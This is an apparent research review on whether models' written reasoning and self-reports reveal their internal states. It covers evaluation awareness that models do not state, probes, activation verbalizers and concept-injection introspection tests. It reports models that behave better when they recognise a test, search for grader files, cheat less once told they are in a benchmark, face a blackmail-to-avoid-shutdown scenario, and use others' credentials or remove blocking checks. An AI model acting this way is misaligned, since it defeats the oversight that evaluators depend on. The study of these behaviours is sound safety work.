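Qwen3-4B, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before writing it, on average. When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, it committed by about token 26 of its response and wrote the verdict at about token 43. When asked whether one sum was larger than another, it committed after about 5 tokens and wrote the verdict at about token 37. Some of these early commitments were to wrong answers, so the measure tracks what the model will output, whether or not it is correct.

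This definition is stricter than asking whether a probe can read the answer, but an investigator can apply it only after the response is complete, because the preference could change again before then. It also depends on the phrases chosen for "yes" and "no". Steering the activations shifted $\delta_t$ but did not reliably change the written answer, so a stable preference may not cause the answer. The tasks were simple and the answers short, and nobody has shown that the measure works on long reasoning.

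### Tasks that are too long to do silently

The experiments suggest that the text tracks the model's conclusion more closely when the question is harder for the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained to imitate R1. In the first half of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the gap between probe and monitor was smaller for these models than for R1. The same question is harder for a smaller model, so the model has more to work out in writing.

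A model's layers limit how many consecutive steps it can do before writing a token, so it has to write down some intermediate results when a task needs more steps than that. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the operations in the longest sequence where each needs the result of the one before and no written token comes in between. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs and the additions in each round can happen at the same time.

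For the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, this opaque serial depth is at most

$$4370+8\log_2 T$$

for a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. The 27-billion-parameter model has a limit of 11,662, so a model with 27 times as many parameters can do at most about 2.6 times as many steps in a row.

We can't tell from these figures how much a model can work out silently. Several thousand elementary operations may be enough for a good deal of planning, but a model may use them inefficiently. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including a standard form of planning, cannot be solved at low depth as they grow, but we can't infer from this how large a problem must be before a particular model needs to write out its reasoning.

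*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) approaches the question from accuracy. Suppose no shallow method, meaning one that does only a limited number of steps in a row, can solve more than 50 per cent of a set of problems, and a model that writes out its reasoning solves 90 per cent. Then on at least 40 per cent of the problems, a shallow method could not have produced its chain of thought. In general,

$$\lambda\ge\text{accuracy with reasoning}-\text{best shallow accuracy},$$

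where $\lambda$ is the share of problems on which the text contains real serial work. This is a lower bound, but the best shallow accuracy is hard to find. The model's own score when it answers immediately could be well below it, and using that score instead would make $\lambda$ look too high.

The argument also depends on the model's architecture. Some proposed models feed their activations back into the network without turning them into words, so they could reason for thousands of steps without writing any of it down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of opaque serial depth that counts a written token as a break in the hidden computation only if the model learned to produce such tokens from human-readable material and still reads them as that kind of material. By this measure, depth has grown slowly across open-weight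 models in recent years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because the measure ignores ordinary training after the first stage, and that training can make the text harder to follow.

An investigator can roughly check how well written reasoning reveals a model's conclusions by comparing the model's accuracy on the relevant tasks with and without that reasoning. If the two accuracies are close, as they often are for recall, the model may have reached its conclusion long before the text shows it, so the text is poor evidence of when it did. If accuracy drops sharply without the text, the model probably reached its conclusion while writing, and the text is a much better guide to it.

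Even on a hard problem, a hint in the prompt can make a model's written reasoning uninformative about how it reached its answer. A physics problem may take more steps than a model can do without writing them down, but if the prompt contains the answer key, the model only has to copy the answer. It could then write out a derivation that played no part in its choice. The difficulty of a task therefore makes the text informative only if the model had no easier way to get the answer, and in the hint experiments, the text often didn't mention the easier way.

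## Unspoken recognition of being tested

A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. Suppose a model sorting a company's email finds evidence of an executive's affair and notices that the story looks invented. It might then behave well without mentioning its suspicion. If it would behave worse in a situation it took to be real, the test makes it look safer than it is.

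### Counting statements

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the transcripts in which a model writes something like "this looks like a test". Evaluators usually have another language model do the counting, which requires only the text and no access to activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning. Some models also searched for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests.

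Evaluators usually treat the number of times a model mentions being tested as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted in 11.0 per cent of tests, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the unprompted mentions would conclude that recognition had fallen by about four-fifths.

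The 45.5 per cent may not be the true rate either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question gives the model a chance to combine clues it had not put together while working.

### Statements without recognition

The count is a lower bound only if there are no false alarms, which have two main sources. One is that the model can write about tests without having recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary on a personal website, gives an example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model). Remarks about being tested were about 30 per cent more common than with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more requests and phrasing its refusals differently, not to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

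The other source is the judge, which can flag remarks that have little to do with recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score responses from 0 for no awareness to 3 for adapting strategically to a test. It scored 6.10 per cent of responses from Olmo3-32B, an open-weight model, above zero, but nearly all of these received a 1, meaning "weak or ambiguous", and only 0.13 per cent received a 2 or 3. Counting every flag therefore gives a rate 47 times as high as counting only scores of 2 or 3, even though the judge had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure.

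The results also depend on which remarks are counted. Donnelly and colleagues distinguish remarks that someone intends to test the model from remarks that a prompt looks like a test question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, their judge found the first kind in none of Qwen3.5-27B's responses and the second kind in 34.5 per cent. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it found the first kind in 14.0 per cent and the second in 0.5 per cent. The second kind of remark can be true even if the model hasn't recognised an evaluation, because a student who pastes in her homework is also giving the model a test question.

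Flags in real conversations are harder to interpret. The same judge flagged remarks about being tested in 9.5 per cent of responses to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Some users may have been testing the chatbot. The model could also have wrongly suspected a test, but that still counts as a true case if the investigator wants to know how often the model treats a situation as a test.

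Different ways of counting how often models state that they are being tested can show opposite trends. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 stated this awareness more often than recent models, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### What the verbalizer readings show

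Researchers can use activation verbalizers, which describe activations in sentences, to look for recognition that a model doesn't state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The descriptions indicated evaluation awareness in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never stated it. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

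To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript of Opus 4.6's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness of being tested if any of its 50 descriptions was flagged. One flagged description from SWE-bench included the benchmark's name.

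Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 97 per cent. This shows that the grader interpreted the descriptions much as people would, but not that the descriptions were correct. One flag among 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, so if the grader wrongly flagged 3 per cent of descriptions independently, it would flag 78 per cent of transcripts in which the model had not recognised a test. The low rate of flags in real conversations rules out errors on that scale there, but not necessarily in text that resembles a test.

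The method can also miss recognition that the model states openly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the rate of recognition measured with the verbalizer was lower than the rate at which the model stated it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss a short remark. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark did not mention a test.

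Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the user prompts for eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, then checked whether the readings fell. One chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

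In another check, they steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On six evaluations, steering towards it raised the readings and steering away lowered them. This happened even on exam questions where the model never mentioned a test.

Both results are expected if the readings track recognition, but they could have another explanation. Rewriting a prompt also removes its exam-like wording, so the readings would fall even if the verbalizer responded only to wording. Steering avoids that problem, but it adds the concept of a test directly to the activations. It therefore shows that the verbalizer can detect the concept, but not that the concept amounts to a belief about the situation when it occurs naturally.

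The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested. They recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions, and say that a reading of 20 per cent does not mean the model recognises a test 20 per cent of the time.

### From a reading to an interval

An investigator who wants an absolute rate anyway can correct the reading for missed cases and false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose the figure for real conversations caps false alarms at 1 per cent, and the sensitivity is between 0.3 and 1. The range for sensitivity is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. For the destructive-action test, the true rate is lowest if the verbalizer misses nothing and has the most false alarms allowed:

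$$\frac{0.16-0.01}{1-0.01}\approx 0.15.$$

The true rate is highest if there are no false alarms and the sensitivity is only 0.3. It is then $0.16/0.3$, or about 53 per cent. So a reading of 16 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 15 to 53 per cent.

The lower end depends heavily on which data the cap on false alarms is based on. Real chats are not much like a coding test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which are a closer match. The method flagged two, or 4 per cent, but with only 50 sessions the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 13.7 per cent.

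| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | True rate if the reading is 16% | True rate if the reading is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (real chats) | 15–53% | 25–87% |
| 4% (coding sessions) | 12–53% | 23–87% |
| 13.7% (coding sessions, allowing for chance) | 3–53% | 14–87% |
| 16% | 0–53% | 12–87% |

The last row gives the range if test-like wording alone triggers false alarms in 16 per cent of transcripts. In that case, every flag in the destructive-action test could be a false alarm, so the lower end falls to zero. This is a realistic concern because both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, and that subject alone seems to have triggered the flags.

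The upper end stays the same in every row because it depends on how much the verbalizer misses. If the sensitivity could be as low as 0.16, a reading of 16 per cent would be compatible with the model recognising every test. (The table also ignores sampling error in the two readings.)

### Agreement on average but not prompt by prompt

A probe takes less compute to run than a verbalizer. In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with models' statements in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator. The average difference between their activations gave the probe's direction.

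At the best layer, the probe distinguished WildChat prompts from prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The models also sometimes mentioned being tested, though at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses scored zero for such mentions. Both measures rose with training. In the smaller Olmo model, the first stage of post-training made the probe more accurate and raised the share of responses with a nonzero score from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent.

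But the models mostly did not mention a test on the prompts that the probe rated most test-like. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the two scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, even the highest correlation was lower than the one obtained with random directions in the activations.

The correlation is low partly because the statements were rare. The highest value, 0.188, came from Qwen3-32B, and only 5.3 per cent of that model's responses received a nonzero score. Even a probe that ranked all of those responses above the rest would have reached a correlation of only about 0.39. The comparison with random directions is therefore better evidence of a mismatch than the low correlation.

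Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models along the probe's direction. On the judge's scale from 0 to 3, pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the scores, which were already close to zero.

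A direction can therefore make a model write about tests even if it doesn't predict when the model normally does so. This may be because recognising a test and deciding to mention it are separate steps. Many prompts might lead the model to recognise a test, while something else in the prompt determines whether it says so. Alternatively, the probe might measure something broader than recognition, such as a formal style.

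### Models trained to signal recognition

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the difference can reveal that recognition even when the model doesn't state it. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalisation?* describes a model organism, based on Llama Nemotron 49B, that was trained to add type hints to Python code when it was being evaluated. Type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds, are easy to count and don't affect whether the code works.

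In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested whether this habit persists without the statements. They had the model regenerate parts of its reasoning until they detected no mention of an evaluation. The Nemotron organism still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like contexts than in matched deployment-like ones. In a smaller organism based on Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3 points. Someone monitoring only the statements would have found no evaluation awareness in either organism.

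The gap gives a lower bound under one assumption. Let $r_E$ and $r_D$ be the shares of evaluation-like and deployment-like tasks that the model treats as tests, and let $b$ be how much this raises the probability of type hints. If the context affects type hints only through recognition, then

$$\text{gap}=b\,(r_E-r_D),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_E-r_D\ge\text{gap},$$

because $b$ cannot exceed 1. The Qwen organism would then treat evaluation-like tasks as tests at least 65.3 percentage points more often than deployment-like ones. But training could also have linked certain words in the prompt directly to type hints, without any recognition in between. The gap would then say nothing about recognition.

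Probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding still distinguished the two contexts after the statements were gone, with an AUC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen. This makes it less likely that a link between a few coding words and type hints explains the result, though the coding and non-coding evaluations could still share a recognisable style.

In a November 2026 study, Donnelly and colleagues sought a signal that would work outside coding. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of evaluations and the symbol from the model's reasoning. The researchers then used the symbol to label each response.

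The table compares the original model's remarks with how often the trained organism used the symbol. The last two columns cover runs in which the system prompt told the organism that it was, or was not, in an evaluation.

| Prompts | Remarks about an intention to test | Remarks about test questions | Symbol | Symbol, told "evaluation" | Symbol, told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
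| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The last two columns show that the symbol depends on more than the format of the question. When the organism had to infer the situation for itself, however, it mostly used the symbol for prompts that look like exam questions. It rarely used it for harmful requests, where the original model was most likely to remark on someone's intentions. In simulated office scenarios that test whether a model will act against its employer, the symbol appeared in only 0.4 per cent of responses, even when the system prompt called the scenario an evaluation. Safety evaluators care most about tests like these, where the symbol seems to miss nearly all recognition of being tested.

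Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to check three ways of reading activations: linear probes; the Jacobian Lens, which resembles the logit lens but approximates the later layers instead of skipping them; and activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all three on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant, and used them on activations from before the symbol appeared.

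The best versions of the three methods had median AUCs of 0.661, 0.717 and 0.632 across four sets of prompts. Even these figures are probably somewhat too high, since each is the best of many versions. On one set of prompts, all three were close to chance.

This failure is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect unstated recognition in a new model. The methods may have missed recognition that was present, or the symbol may track something narrower than recognition. The results for harmful requests and office scenarios suggest that the second possibility explains at least part of the failure.

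### Recognition or test-like text

A probe that separates benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations may detect only that the two kinds of text look different. In the symbol experiment, every prompt from BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A probe could therefore do very well on those prompts without detecting recognition.

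Donnelly and colleagues tested a probe that used 16 contrasting pairs of prompts from the same earlier work as the August study's probe. It scored 0.931 on the BBH prompts but 0.477, no better than guessing, on WildChat. Such probes separated WildChat from a benchmark in the August study, but this one could not identify which WildChat prompts the organism would treat as tests. The studies used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that success at separating two datasets is weak evidence that a probe detects recognition.

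Heidari and colleagues mention a similar criticism by Devbunova (2026), who warns that prompt format can explain the results of such probes. They reply that their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. This makes it less likely that the probe's direction encodes style, but the benchmark prompts and conversations they used to test the probe did differ in style, length and topic, which could still have affected the scores.

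Detecting test-like text is enough for some purposes. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and used them to score how authentic evaluation prompts looked. An evaluator can use such scores to find and rewrite artificial prompts without knowing whether the model concluded that it was being tested. She would need to know this to claim that the model recognised 16 per cent of tests.

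A better check would keep the task the same and change only what the model has reason to believe about it. For example, an investigator could add "this is not an evaluation" to the system prompt. A probe for recognition should then give a lower score, while a probe that merely responds to words about testing might give a higher one because the prompt now contains "evaluation". The investigator could also try the probe on a real user's request for help with an exam paper.

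Steering can show whether the model uses the information. Anthropic suppressed the representation of being tested in Opus 4.6 and repeated its behavioural tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. So the model probably uses something in that representation. But considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If it also does this with real users, suppressing the representation would make the model look less safe than it is in practice.

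Token probabilities could help investigators who can't see activations. Aranguri's *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* proposes using them to detect when a model recognizes a test. They could show that the model was fairly likely to mention the test but happened not to.

### Recent system cards and evaluators' responses

Developers now publish readings of models' internal states alongside counts of the models' statements. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations suggested that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized".

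*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, were judged to contain evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a particular choice. The comparable figures are 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting towards these figures. Transcripts in which the model recognised a test without acting on it score lower, so 43 per cent could understate recognition. It could also be too high if the tools or the judge indicate connections that don't exist.

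cheema's main complaint is that the system card barely estimates how the recognition changes behaviour, either in direction or in size. Other recent results show that the direction can't be taken for granted. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 worked in an environment that offered an opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

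Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI found the opposite pattern in six of its models. The researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models stated that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Yet they respected the warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

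The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately. Still, an evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether the result overstates or understates how safely the model behaves.

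Some evaluators have responded by declining to draw conclusions. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its measurements show, and that this weakens the evidence from behavioural tests.

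Developers are also trying to make tests more realistic, but OpenAI says a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and real use, and runs auditing agents that search for failures. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing checks that blocked their progress.

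## Models' reports about their own internal states

An investigator can also ask a model whether it inferred that its user is British. The model might answer that it did, because of the spelling, and this might be true. But models learn from text in which people explain what they noticed and why, so a model can write a plausible answer even if it never made the inference. It can also work out the answer from the spelling after it is asked, just as the investigator could.

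### Conditions for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. Two of them are that the report must be *accurate* and that it must be *grounded*, meaning that it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate but may not be grounded, because the model may only be repeating what it learned in training.

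*Internality* rules out reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output, such as a report that its last three replies all mentioned the sea. *Metacognitive representation* rules out reports that merely turn a state into words. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the push then makes "love" the next word. The answer is right, but the model had no internal representation of the push beforehand. Lindsey does not test this condition directly, but asks questions that need a further step, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought.

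Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that to count as introspecting, a model should report its state more reliably than an outsider could infer it with the same amount of computation or less. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour.

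Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples tokens. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had reported that a model could identify its temperature from a sentence it had just written. In the new test, models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the actual setting. It seems to have inferred the temperature from the sentence's style, which is available to any reader.

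### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment, first released in October 2025, creates a state in a model and tests whether the model can report it. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations. In some trials Lindsey added one of the vectors to the activations, and the model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word, and then named the word correctly.

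Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. With injections in later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported one only after writing the word. Very strong injections produced garbled text. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model wrote "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" just after denying that it detected anything.

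Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be about four times as strong to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 of 100.

### Error rates of the reports

Trials with and without an injected concept give the sensitivity and specificity of a model's reports, both of which are needed to calculate a bound. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) measured both in open-weight models, using 500 concepts for Gemma 3 27B. It counted any report of an injection, whether or not the model named the concept.

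| Model | Layer | Reports with an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (must name the concept) | about two-thirds through | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 37 of 62 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after post-training | 37 of 62 | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, with refusal removed | 37 of 62 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, Gemma reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one, so its reports contained no information about them. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reports became more accurate between two stages of post-training. After training to imitate example answers, OLMo reported an injection 11.5 percentage points *less* often when there was one than when there wasn't. After the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often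 when there was one, with almost no false alarms.

The last row comes from a test by Macar and colleagues of whether post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, and Gemma's reports of injections became about six times as common.

The two post-trained versions would report injections at very different rates in the same trials. If 2 per cent of trials had an injection, ordinary Gemma would report one in about 0.2 per cent of trials and the altered version in 8.4 per cent. If half of the trials had one, the figures would be 5.4 and about 36 per cent. Ordinary Gemma's reports give a lower bound on the true rate, but they miss nine-tenths of the injections. The altered version overstates the rate when injections occur in fewer than about 17 per cent of trials and understates it when they are more frequent.

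Removing refusal may not have made Gemma better at distinguishing the two kinds of trial. Signal detection theory, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies to models' self-reports, treats the ability to distinguish two cases and the readiness to answer yes as separate quantities. In the simplest version of the theory, a model with rates of 63.8 and 7.3 per cent would drop to 10.8 and 0.1 per cent if it only became less ready to answer yes, and a rate of 0.1 per cent could easily appear as zero. Post-training would then have moved Gemma's cutoff for answering yes, a cutoff much like the one that made a small model answer YES to every logic problem.

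These rates also depend on the concept and the question. With a stronger injection, Gemma reported 66.1 per cent of injections for 242 of the concepts and 8.8 per cent for the other 258, although part of this gap exists because the researchers grouped the concepts by how often Gemma detected them. When they asked only whether Gemma noticed anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, it missed more injections and gave more false alarms. An investigator therefore can't apply the rates in the table to a state that arises without an injection in an ordinary conversation.

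### Injected thoughts and other anomalies

An injected vector might simply make a model more likely to answer yes. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, where injections raised the score for "yes" almost identically on the introspective question and on a factual question whose answer was no (a correlation of 0.999). This bias doesn't seem to explain the results for larger models. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors into Gemma, in each direction. If a single direction controlled the answer, at most one of these opposite vectors could make Gemma report an injection, but both did in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

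Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that when a concept is injected, open-weight models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify the concept, and default to common words such as "apple". The concept named in a report may therefore be a guess even when the model is right that something is unusual.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials with unaltered activations but a prompt such as "You are obsessed with X". When Llama 3.1 70B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", it detected many real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but it also labelled the obsessive prompts as injections. When it could choose between a change to the text, a change to its activations and no change, it performed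 near chance. Gemma 3 27B mostly reported no change and also failed to distinguish the two manipulations.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it without merely translating it into an answer. This is partly a dispute about what "introspection" means. The trials with obsessive prompts matter to an investigator because the state is absent in them. Specificity measured only on plain prompts will be too high if the real conversations contain strange ones.

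### Labels that the input gives away

Another kind of test uses labels computed from the model's own activations. Researchers call it biofeedback, after the technique of showing people their heart rate so that they learn to control it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to separate short first-person sentences that described unethical acts from ones that didn't. They labelled each sentence by where its activations lay along the probe's direction, put some labelled sentences in a prompt, and had the model label new ones. The model did considerably better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

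Singh and colleagues point out that the model could get these labels right just by judging whether a sentence describes something morally wrong. To prevent this, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations, and the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. When the labels came instead from the direction along which the activations varied most, a linear probe on the input embeddings (the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them) usually matched or beat the model.

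They found the same problem in a test of competing beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). A prompt in this test might present evidence that Rome is the capital of France, contradicting the model's knowledge that it is Paris. The model had to predict whether "Paris" had low, medium or high dominance in its own activations. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a probe that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", and 42 per cent for always choosing the most common level.

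For a text $t$, activations $h(t)$ and a label $y$, Singh and colleagues require the mutual information $I(t;y)$ to be low and $I(h(t);y)$ to be high. No biofeedback test can literally meet this condition, because with fixed weights the text determines the activations and the activations determine the label, so both quantities equal the entropy of $y$. The condition makes sense if it refers to usable information. Concept injection avoids the problem because the text is the same with and without the injected vector.

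A model may have access to some of its internal states but not to an arbitrary direction in its activations that it has to find from a few examples. The results with shuffled labels therefore do not prove that models lack access to their activations.

A corrected biofeedback test would use labels that neither a simple classifier nor another model could predict from the text, and a corrected injection test would include changes to the prompt that are as conspicuous as the injections. Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a *second-order* process, one that takes another of the model's computations as its input. Reading its own activations is not enough, because a model also does that when it classifies the sentiment of a review, which is not considered introspection. Singh and colleagues would look for separate circuits and separate kinds of failure, such as a right answer with the wrong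 confidence.

Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma that respond to an injected vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other components in later layers. Singh and colleagues regard this circuit as compatible with ordinary anomaly detection. Investigators who only want to know how often reports are wrong don't need to settle whether the circuit is just anomaly detection, but they still need the controls on the input.

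### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

A model with privileged access to its own internal states should also predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same record of the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it used information missing from the record. But it could have made these predictions without examining any internal state, by running the hypothetical question through its own weights and describing the result.

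Other comparisons found that models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* reported training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how their own and each other's answers would change if the prompt changed. Training improved their predictions considerably, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

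*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their later behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when the other models were stronger. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning text before explaining themselves. In models that do write such text, the text could account for some of the advantage.

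The studies used different models and behaviours, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Even a model that clearly predicts itself better than any outsider does could still overstate or understate how often it gives in to pressure.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that a model can report. They used the Jacobian Lens, which assigns each token a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later, on average over many texts. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, typically about 25 in the middle layers. They define the J-space as the set of activations that such small combinations of directions can form.

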